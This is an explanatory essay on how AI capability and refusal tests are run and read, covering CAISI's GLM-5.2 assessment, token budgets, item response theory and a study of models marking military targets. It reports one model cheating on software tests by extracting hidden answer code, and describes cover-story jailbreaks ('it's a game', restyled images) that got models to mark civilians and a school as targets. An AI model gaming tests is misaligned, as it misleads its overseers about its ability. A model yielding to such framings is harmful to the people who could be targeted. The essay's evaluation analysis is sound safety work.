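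A common mistake is to test a substitute that is easier than the real task. Two studies measured uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the system than with the other means they have. In one, which CSIS cites, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed the practical work. Someone who had seen only the written test would probably have overestimated the danger of that generation of models.

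### Choosing tests the model has not seen

Models train on text from the internet, where people post test questions with their solutions. A model can then recall an answer, as GPT-4 did with the cause-and-effect problems, and score higher than its ability warrants. The usual remedy is to write new questions and keep them private.

CAISI did this for software engineering with a test called PortBench. The model must rewrite a working command-line tool in a different programming language, and CAISI runs the new version against hidden test cases. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which is older than both Claude models in Z.ai's comparison. Z.ai's claim therefore fails on this test, although it may hold for the tasks the company had in mind.

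The questions stay private only while nobody else handles them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai never saw the questions. But it reached the American models through cloud services, so it had to send them to others. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has started a voluntary programme that, according to Wilson (2026), also gives models unseen, or "blind", data to process, beginning with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

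A test can also be too easy. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 and the four models compared with it all scored between 95% and 100%. All five are therefore good at competition problems for schoolchildren, but the results are no use for ranking them. When scores bunch near the top, the assessor needs harder questions.

### Fixing the version and the settings

A model's name does not fully identify what an evaluator tested. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which stores its weights as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. Compression saves memory but can reduce accuracy. CAISI otherwise used Z.ai's recommended settings, including the maximum amount of reasoning before an answer.

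As it had with DeepSeek V4, CAISI checked its set-up against the developer's own scores, this time on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. It reproduced both of Z.ai's scores. If its own scores had been much lower, the most likely explanation would have been a faulty installation or damage from the compression.

This check is good but limited, because both tests consist of short-answer questions. A model that is properly set up for those can still be badly set up for hours of work with software tools. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test in which models repair real software faults, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It suggests that the likely reasons are its instructions, agent software and budgets.

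Academic studies often test models weaker than the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine and law. It placed the models on a general capability scale from the research group Epoch AI, and compared each paper's best model with the strongest one available at the time of that paper's tests. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

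Most papers don't give a testing date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that give the date and use a model on Epoch's scale, the median gap was 3.52 points. This smaller figure is based on more reliable data, but researchers careful enough to record the date may also be better at choosing models. Either way, a paper reporting that "AI" failed at a task is often about a model that was already behind.

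### Reducing refusals

Scoring software usually counts a refusal as a failure, which can make a model look less capable than it is. An assessor can read the failed runs to see whether the model got stuck or refused.

CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, with their system-level safeguards switched off. These safeguards are filters around the model that can block a request or an answer. GLM-5.2 had none to switch off, because anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without them. CAISI left the model-level safeguards, the refusals that developers train into the model itself, active in all the models.

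Switching off the American filters makes the comparison of the models fairer but less realistic about what the public can get, because ordinary customers of the American companies still face the filters.

CAISI tested the model with its trained refusals in place, so the scores are lower bounds on what it can do. Refusals probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, since the model never refused in a separate check on ten of those tasks. CAISI didn't test a copy with the refusals removed, which anyone with the weights could make, and it didn't train the model further to estimate the worst case.

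### Supplying prompts and tools

For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a three-line formatting instruction from Z.ai that told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence. Without it, GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower. The five models differ by less than four percentage points on each of these tests, so leaving out the instruction could have moved GLM-5.2 from level with the others to clearly last. Trying several wordings takes little effort and shows whether a score depends on one of them.

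Longer tasks also need agent software, often called a scaffold, which passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. CAISI used a simple scaffold called ReAct, in which the model takes an action, receives the result and then takes another action. The international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), excluded agent tests from its best-practice guide, noting that they raise further questions about the agent's reliability, the scaffold's design and the set-up of the sealed environment in which the agent works.

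Tests like CAISI's would seriously understate what customers can do if elaborate commercial scaffolds did much better than a simple loop. In February METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, checked this on software tasks. It ran Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and compared them with METR's general-purpose scaffolds. It then resampled the results many times to allow for chance. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, about what would be expected if it and METR's scaffold were equally good, and Codex in only 14.5%.

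The products may have performed worse because their makers designed them to work with a person. GPT-5 in Codex often stopped and offered to do more, although no user was there to answer. METR's result is reassuring about simple scaffolds for these two models, but nobody has shown that it holds for GLM-5.2.

Giving a model hacking tools also puts people outside the test at risk. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its cyber evaluation in July 2026 affected systems outside the company, so tests of this kind need strong isolation. On 1 October, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published changes to the security of its own tests and described the work that remained.

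### Matching the computing budget to the user

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every test limits how many a model may use. A model that runs out halfway through a task fails it, even if it might have finished with more tokens.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at AISI, measured the effect of these limits in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests, with five attempts at each task in each of two conditions. They raised the budgets above what published evaluations typically use, let the models submit answers repeatedly, and condensed the earlier part of long runs so the models could continue.

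| Test | Budget raised from | to | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

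The gains in the top two rows varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The software tests started with large budgets, so their results are weak evidence that budgets hardly matter there. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two tests by about 25%. Extra tokens seem to help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and least where it gets no useful feedback, which may be why HealthBench scores barely changed.

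Feedback from the assessor also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they did not. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but much less so for a patient asking about symptoms. McFadyen and colleagues also gave credit for the best answer in a run. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores on most tests fell, sometimes because a model had found the right answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user who cannot recognise the right answer could also end up with a worse one.

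Tight token budgets distort results most on long tasks. AISI finds that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

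The token budget has a large effect on a popular measure called the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given probability. For the best models on AISI's shorter hacking tasks, the horizon at an 80% success rate rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the small budget had also made progress look slower than it was.

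An assessor can check whether a token budget was too small by plotting the success rate against the tokens used. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues found that the curves for all ten models they examined on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens. A flat curve is better evidence that the model has reached its limit, though a different scaffold might still raise the score.

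The budget should match what the user in question could spend. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all the attempts divided by the number that worked. If a run costs $10 and one in five succeeds, a success costs $50, which most petty criminals could afford. Testing only at budgets that are convenient for a laboratory would miss attacks like these, while a score that costs thousands of dollars per task to reach is mainly relevant to states and rich companies.

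CAISI allowed GLM-5.2 one million "weighted" tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive. It counted tokens the model wrote at full weight and tokens the model reread at a small fraction of that, so the true total could be many times larger. CAISI reports one score at one budget for each test, so a reader cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 would have gained on its rivals or fallen further behind if they had all worked longer.

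Future users may also find better prompts and tools than the assessor did. METR (2024) suggested adding a safety margin for such improvements, whether they come from the developer or from people who have stolen the weights.

### Repeating the runs and reading them

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. When McFadyen and colleagues compared generations of models, they counted a task as within a model's ability only if the model succeeded in at least two attempts, so that a single lucky run would not count. Repeats are expensive, and most are wasted on tasks that a model always or never solves. AISI has released a program that continues testing where the result is uncertain and stops where it is precise or stable.

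Repeating a faulty test does not correct the fault, so someone has to read what happened during it. When METR examined tasks where Claude Code or Codex had done surprisingly badly, it found that the scoring software had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. In other tests, a second AI model marks the answers. Carro and colleagues advise against using one from the same family as the model being tested, because models tend to favour answers like their own.

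The opposite error is to accept a success that the model did not earn. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on its ReAct scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon, this time at a 50% success rate, in three ways:

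- about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours
- about 71 hours if METR discards the cheating runs, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

All three figures come from the same runs. Harding and Sharadin's account of ability best supports discarding the runs in which the model stole the answer, because a model that does this is not attempting the task. But discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. Counting the thefts as failures mixes the model's ability with its tendency to break rules, and counting them as successes credits it with programming it never did. The thefts do show some skill at finding weaknesses in a test environment, which someone assessing hacking ability would want to record separately.

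METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. The Decoder also notes that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more, so a few results can change a high estimate substantially. METR relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its rivals.

### Comparing the result with other models and with people

A score of 39.3% on CTF-Archive means very little without other models' scores to compare it with. CAISI tested several other models alongside GLM-5.2, and the table below shows its main scores. The figure after each ± is the standard error, roughly how far chance would typically move the score.

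| Test (%) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | – | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
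| FrontierScience | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

GLM-5.2 scores well behind the best American models on the two hacking tests, but it is level with Opus 4.8 on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Someone could present it as an equal by quoting only the GPQA-Diamond result.

Z.ai also called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI agrees that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but CAISI counts hacking as coding. On the two software-engineering tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 differ by less than the uncertainty in their scores, so CAISI's agreement seems to depend largely on the hacking results.

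The assessment has no human scores, so it ranks GLM-5.2 against other models but not against a professional hacker. A fair comparison with people would give both sides the same tools and report the model's cost and the people's time. Time horizons offer an indirect comparison, since they measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. AISI warns that this is an imperfect guide because some work that is slow for people is easy for a machine.

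### Item response theory and the 400-point scale

To combine its tests into one figure, CAISI again used the method it had applied to DeepSeek V4, which is called item response theory. It predicts the chance of success from a model's ability *θ* minus a task's difficulty *δ*. In points on CAISI's scale, the formula is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*θ* − *δ*)/400)).

It is easier to follow in terms of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

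*p* / (1 − *p*) = 10^((*θ* − *δ*)/400).

Every 400 points of extra ability multiplies the odds by 10. Chess ratings use the same spacing.

If one model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, a model 200 points weaker has odds of 10^(−0.5), or about 0.32, which gives a success rate of 0.32/1.32, or about 24%. With a 400-point deficit, the rate would be 9%. On an easier task that the stronger model solves 90% of the time, a model 200 points weaker still succeeds 74% of the time. The main reason for using the scale is that the same gap in ability produces different gaps in percentage points, depending on how hard the tasks are.

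CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. Adding 100 points to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so a model's score is meaningful only relative to another model's. The method can also fill gaps, as it did for DeepSeek V4's hacking score, if a model has attempted enough of the other tasks.

On this scale, GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. CAISI calculated hacking ability separately, and the nearest match was Opus 4.6, which was about four months old. As with DeepSeek V4, someone worried about cyberattacks should use the hacking figure.

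The calculation assumes that a more able model has a better chance at every task, but AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set. CAISI chose this version of the theory because it is simple and predicts results well, which is reasonable for a general ranking. For a particular dangerous task, a model's results on that task are better evidence than *θ*. NIST has tried a related family of statistical models on 22 language models. These also estimate how hard each question is and can show the assessor which questions give odd results.

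Odds also help in judging whether GLM-5.2 had memorised public tests, a question raised by the PortBench result. If it had, it should look much closer to Claude on a public test than on a private one. It does in percentage points, trailing Opus 4.8 by 12 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 19 on the private PortBench. But treating both scores as simple success rates gives Opus 4.8 odds about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on each test. This calculation is rough and the two tests are quite different, but it gives no sign of memorisation. PortBench is good evidence against Z.ai's comparison with Claude, but it does little to explain why Z.ai got a more flattering result.

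### Reporting the set-up with the score

Few published evaluations give readers enough information for checks like these. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could examine report when the testing took place. Of the papers in that group about models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% report whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of summaries draw conclusions about "AI" in general when the researchers had tested particular models.

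Small omissions can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine choices each let a model show 95% of what it could do, and the losses multiply, only 63% remains. They acknowledge that real losses interact and can partly cancel out, so the figure is an illustration and shouldn't be used to correct scores. They propose a 13-item checklist for authors that includes the exact model version, test date, reasoning mode and tools.

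Government testers are still working out their standards. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide open for comment until the end of March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. CAISI's reports have improved. In December 2025 it published percentages without error estimates for Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, whereas the GLM-5.2 assessment gives an error estimate for almost every score.

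A report should also name anyone who could have changed it. METR opens its account of GPT-5.6 Sol by disclosing that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The set-up should be in the same sentence as the score, because people quote single sentences without the appendix. AISI does this for one of its time horizons. It estimates that in its own set-up, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, so long as they resemble the tasks in its test. A similar sentence for GLM-5.2 might be: "In July 2026 the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, with its trained refusals in place, solved 39.3% (± 2.9) of CAISI's 285 capture-the-flag exercises, using a simple agent and up to a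 million weighted tokens for each." The sentence is long, but it lets a critic who thinks the result is wrong see which condition to change.

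## How a stated purpose changes what a model will do

A language model may refuse to mark the military targets in a drone photograph, then mark them when the user adds that the photograph comes from a video game. The stated purpose changes the model's propensity, meaning how readily it attempts the task, while its ability to read the photograph stays the same. Assessors need to measure refusals separately from ability, because counting a refusal as a failure underrates the model's ability, and ignoring it overrates what an ordinary user can get from the model.

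*Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, separates a model's dangerous knowledge from its readiness to give that knowledge to a terrorist. A model that learns to reason like a chemist will be able to reason about explosives, whatever its developer wants. Capability limits how much help a model could give, while the developer's guardrails and the model's disposition determine how much a user receives. The article reports a pilot test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism in which almost a third of responses gave meaningful help to users preparing terrorist acts. That figure doesn't measure the models' capability, because some of the other responses may have come from models that could have given the answer but withheld it.

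### The Vals study

On 17 November 2026, Vals AI, a San Francisco company that tests AI models, published the study *Frontier Models Have Few Guardrails Around Autonomous Weapons*. Its lead researchers were Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*. CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026) reports that they tested 14 models from eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek.

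Models usually refused when researchers at Vals asked them to decide on a strike. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* explains that the researchers therefore asked them to do smaller tasks, either marking potential targets or reporting whether people were visible. An autonomous weapon could use either answer.

For the main test, Vals generated nearly 200 images of an invented battlefield in eastern Ukraine, as seen from three kinds of drone. The images contained soldiers and military vehicles as well as villages, civilians and ambulances. Vals counted how often a model marked at least one target. When the request included no cover story, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro did so in 79% of responses, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in 73% and its Opus 5.5 in 71%, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

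A second test used real satellite images of Minab, Iran, that show a school next to a military site. A US strike hit the school on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Nothing in the study suggests that an AI model chose that target. Vals asked each model 32 times to identify military objectives, and NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports how often each one picked the school.

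| What Vals counted | Model | Plain request | Described as a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone views with at least one target marked | GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 92% |
| Drone views with at least one target marked | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 82% |
| Times the model picked the school | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 of 32 | 23 of 32 |
| Times the model picked the school | Three OpenAI models | 0 of 32 each | 9, 11 and 13 of 32 |

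The game story multiplied GPT-6 Astra's odds of marking a target by about 180 and Sonnet 5.5's by about 8. It made no detectable difference to how often Opus 5.5 picked the school, since one extra trial in 32 is well within chance. A cover story can't increase compliance much when a model already complies with the plain request.

Terrill (2026) reports in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* that about half the models identified targets immediately and almost all did when told the task was for a game. "About half" depends on how often a model must mark targets to be counted, because every model marked a target at least sometimes.

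In a third test, Vals showed the models a scene, asked whether people were visible, and after a "yes" showed them the same place after a simulated strike. Most models kept answering. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refused after a few rounds, but continued to the end when Vals described the exercise as a game. The pictures could also suggest a purpose. When Vals restyled them to look like computer graphics, Opus 5.5's refusal rate in one fixed sequence fell from about 90% to about 20%. According to CNews, the model wrote in one refusal that the images were too realistic to rule out real use. That is consistent with the effect of restyling, although a model's explanation of its own output isn't always reliable.

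### What Vals did not score

Vals did not measure whether the marked targets were correct. A response that marked one tank counted the same as one that put boxes around 14 civilians, as Opus 5.5 did in one scene. The first two rows of the table therefore show compliance rates.

GPT-6 Astra's 6% would be hard to interpret by itself. OpenAI's models often answered plain requests with an empty list, which could mean that the model saw no targets or declined to name them. Astra scored 92% on the game version, so inability can't explain most of those empty lists.

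The results for the school are more ambiguous. NDTV writes that models "misidentified" it, which suggests that they mistook it for a military building, but they might instead have recognised a school and marked it anyway because it was next to a compound. One could distinguish these explanations by showing a model the same photograph and asking only what each building is. If it labels the building a school and later marks it as a target, a failure to recognise the school doesn't explain the marking.

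The study covers models on public sale, but the Pentagon also has versions made for government use. Vals left out the legal checks and human review that armies apply to targets. It acknowledged that general-purpose models are slow for live targeting and that drones carry little computing power. Vals saw a more immediate use in having a model label large amounts of battlefield video and then training a smaller targeting system on the labels. The labeling can be slow, but the labels would still have to be fairly accurate, so the missing accuracy score matters there too.

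### How refusals follow the developer's choices

Vals also compared older and newer models on the satellite photographs. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of responses, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over roughly the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. Differences in how the companies trained their models are a much more likely explanation than changes in capability, which would mean that Grok lost most of its ability to read satellite photographs in a year.

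The researchers link Anthropic's change to the January 2026 rewrite of Claude's constitution, which they say lacks the old version's emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits, but a year of other training changes could also explain the shift, and Anthropic's spokesperson did not directly answer the question. Someone could test the explanation by training two copies of one model, each on a different version of the constitution, and giving both the same photographs.

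A developer's training can also depart from its written rules. Anthropic has explicitly barred customers from using Claude to build targeting software since 8 October 2026, yet Opus 5.5 marked targets on request a few weeks later. A refusal is good evidence that training produced a limit, whether or not the developer planned it. When a model complies, the developer may have approved of the use or may never have tested for it.

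### CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2

When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, it measured refusals separately from capability. In the refusal tests, unlike in the capability tests, it used the public versions of the American models, with their external filters on.

In one test, CAISI made 30 single-question requests for help with cyberattacks, covering planning attacks, writing malicious code, sabotage and getting past common defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, both with and without a jailbreak. CAISI chose the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. It also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write something useless. The jailbreaks tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

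In the other test, CAISI gave each model ten exploit-development tasks from ExploitBench, the browser-hacking benchmark. It allowed up to 300 turns and recorded when each model started refusing or its filters activated. GLM-5.2 never refused.

All 30 questions stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose because, CAISI explains, many cyber tasks are dual-use. A browser company, for example, pays people to build attacks on its own product so that it can tell which flaws are urgent. If a question asks for such an attack without giving a reason, nobody can tell whether a refusal means the safeguards worked or a legitimate engineer was blocked. Refusing is clearly right when the question says that the user wants to rob strangers.

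This clarity also limits the test to criminals who announce their plans. A more careful criminal can leave out the reason, and the ExploitBench result suggests that GLM-5.2 would then help. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the request isn't overtly malicious.

That conclusion is sound, but the two tests don't show how much of the difference is due to the stated purpose. The first used single questions and the second used long tasks with tools, and the tasks were also different. GLM-5.2 might refuse less often in any long task with tools, even one with a stated criminal purpose.

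In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested and much more often than the American ones. Like Vals, CAISI scored compliance in this test without checking accuracy, so a model that gave confident but wrong answers would look more dangerous than it is.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so the results don't reflect any filters Z.ai may add to its own service. They also show only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts. CAISI calls its results a lower bound because anyone with the weights can remove much of the refusal training by a method called abliteration.

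### Changing one thing at a time

To measure how a stated purpose affects a model, an assessor should change only the purpose in the request. For GLM-5.2, that would mean taking one browser flaw, with the same tools and token budget, and writing several versions of the request. One gives no reason, another says that the user works for the browser's maker and is checking a patch, and a third says that the user wants to steal passwords. The assessor runs each version many times and compares the refusal rates. Using the version with no reason as a baseline, the assessor can measure the effect of stating a malicious purpose and how much a legitimate one helps. The effect of the legitimate purpose matters because an attacker could falsely claim it. Each purpose needs several wordings because the result may otherwise depend on a particular phrase.

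The same design works for incentives and settings, such as a promised reward, a deadline or a sign that somebody is watching. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) put models into a simulated conflict lasting several turns, in which they acted as agents and chose targets. Its measures include how often a model targets civilian objects and how often it targets dual-use ones. Vals could have added similar measures to its drone test, which would have distinguished the tank from the ambulance.

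Another error is to score models only on their risky answers, because a model that refused everything would then come top. *FORTRESS*, by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, avoids this by pairing each of 1,010 harmful prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime with a harmless version. Each model gets one score for risky answers and another for refusing harmless requests. Among the models tested, which are now old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score of about 14 out of 100 but the highest score for refusing harmless requests, 21.8. DeepSeek-R1 scored 78 for risk and almost zero for needless refusals.

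Assessors should also sort the replies into more than two groups. Scoring software that records only whether the model marked a target gives the same result for a refusal, an empty list and a failed attempt, but only the failed attempt provides much evidence about capability.

The number of trials limits what the comparison can detect. A model that picks the school in 0 of 32 trials could still have a true rate as high as about 9%, but a rise from 0 to 13 is far too large to be chance.

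### A formula for propensity

A rate from one set of prompts has the same weakness as a single capability score, because it changes with the mix of prompts. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) offer a way to estimate the tendency behind the rates. They start from item response theory, which CAISI used for its rankings. In that theory, the chance of success rises steadily with ability. Propensities differ because a model can fail by having too much of one as well as too little.

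One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The options are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the middle one is best. A very cautious model takes the certain $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500. Success requires a level of caution inside a band, with a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*:

*p* = *A* · σ(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) · σ(*a*(*u* − *θ*)).

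Here *θ* is the model's propensity, in this case its aversion to risk, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. The first σ is small when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second is small when it has too much. The slope *a* sets how sharply success falls off at the edges of the band, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use a steeper slope for narrow bands. The factor *A* scales the curve so that *p* equals 1 in the middle of the band.

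For the gambling question, they set the limits at −3 and 1. A model at −1 always chooses well, and a model at either limit does so about half the time. With their adjustments and a starting slope of 1, a model at 2 would choose well only about 17% of the time. If the upper limit is infinite, the second σ equals 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary one for capability.

To use it, they needed a band for every question, so they wrote rubrics describing seven levels of each propensity and had GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, assign each band's limits. They then looked for the *θ* that made a model's answers most likely. They kept the questions easy so that wrong answers would reflect a tendency and not a lack of skill.

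Researchers tested six families of models on four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They pushed the models in both directions on each and measured how far *θ* moved. Estimates from one set of questions predicted behaviour on other tasks. Propensity and capability together predicted behaviour better than either alone.

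That last result supports measuring both, although choosing between red and blue pots is very different from choosing targets. The bands also depend on GPT-4.1's judgement, and people would disagree about where the band should be for requests about weapons. For example, an army that wants vehicles found and medics left alone needs a model that marks neither too little nor too much, while a developer that prohibits the use wants the model to mark nothing.

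Using one *θ* for each model would also hide the effect that Vals found. For the drone pictures, the method would need separate estimates for the plain request and the game, and the difference between them would measure that effect.

### "It refuses, so it is not a military tool"

A developer or owner who argues this way is using what a model tends to do as evidence of what it can do, what it is meant for, or both. GPT-6 Astra seemed almost useless for targeting when asked plainly, but adding one sentence about a game raised the figure to 92%. Users can train the refusals out of an open-weight model. A government may also have a version that refuses less, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov, whose remaining refusals themselves became a legal issue.

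Marking targets when asked also doesn't prove that a model is a military tool. A program that drew a box around everything in every picture would score 100% on Vals's main measure but would be useless to an army that needed to hit specific targets. Willingness doesn't show what a developer built the model for, either. Google replied to the study that its models are not designed or intended for such purposes. This may well be true, but it answers the third of the assessor's questions, and Vals had raised a version of the first.

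Anthropic's spokesperson said that the study assesses Claude's image recognition and not its competence in a real military operation. The spokesperson is right that it doesn't assess military competence, but calling it an assessment of image recognition gives it too much credit, because it never checked what the models recognised. The company also says that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The boxes around ambulances are consistent with that, but a claim about reliability needs a test with known correct answers.

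Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes the company's tests of models on tasks such as using scraps of information to locate people and engineering drones to hit a moving target. It reports that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that previously only a few highly trained experts could do. A model can be useful for those tasks and still be too unreliable to fire a weapon unsupervised.

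### What safeguards do for ordinary users

Anthropic concludes that capable models need safety measures on the platform through which people use them, and gives as an example a new classifier, a program that screens requests or answers. This is the developers' best argument that refusals matter, because most people use a model as the company serves it, and for them a refusal is an obstacle. On plain requests, none of the three OpenAI models picked the school in Minab. CAISI's biology results also support the argument, since the American models, tested with their filters on, answered far fewer sensitive questions than GLM-5.2.

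Refusals alone do little to stop a persistent user. If a model complied at random with 6% of requests, a user who sent the same request 20 times would have about a 71% chance of getting at least one answer. Real refusals are less random, because some pictures may never get a response, but a persistent user can also change the wording. The developer therefore has to notice the attempts and stop them. Anthropic says it bans users for this kind of request, and OpenAI says it suspends accounts. Neither measure works against someone running downloaded weights on their own computer.

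In the Vals study, this second layer was missing or did not respond. No classifier blocked any of the researchers' requests, although the companies use classifiers to filter requests about biological weapons and cyberattacks. Vals told the developers about its results on 1 November and waited two weeks before publishing. According to CNews, one company called the problem among the most serious gaps in its defences. OpenAI said it was working on updates to cover drone requests, including those disguised as a simulation or a game, and Anthropic said more safeguards were coming soon.

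Vals could test those promises by running the same drone pictures through the updated products. If GPT-6 Astra's 92% fell close to 6%, ordinary users would have lost the easiest way round its refusals. The rerun would need some cover stories that OpenAI hadn't seen, in case the update caught only the word "game". It should also include a rescue team's request to find people in the same pictures, because otherwise a filter that blocked rescuers too could get an excellent score.

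## What a test result supports

Test results usually reach the public as one of three claims: that a model can do something, that it cannot, or that it would make a difference to people who want to do it. Good evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for the others. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results relevant to all three. UK AISI and CAISI published it on 23 July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model and a few days before the company planned to publish the weights.

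Kimi K3 was given two hacking tests. ExploitBench is the set of 41 browser flaws that CAISI had used on GLM-5.2. The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Browser flaws on which the model achieved code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
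| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
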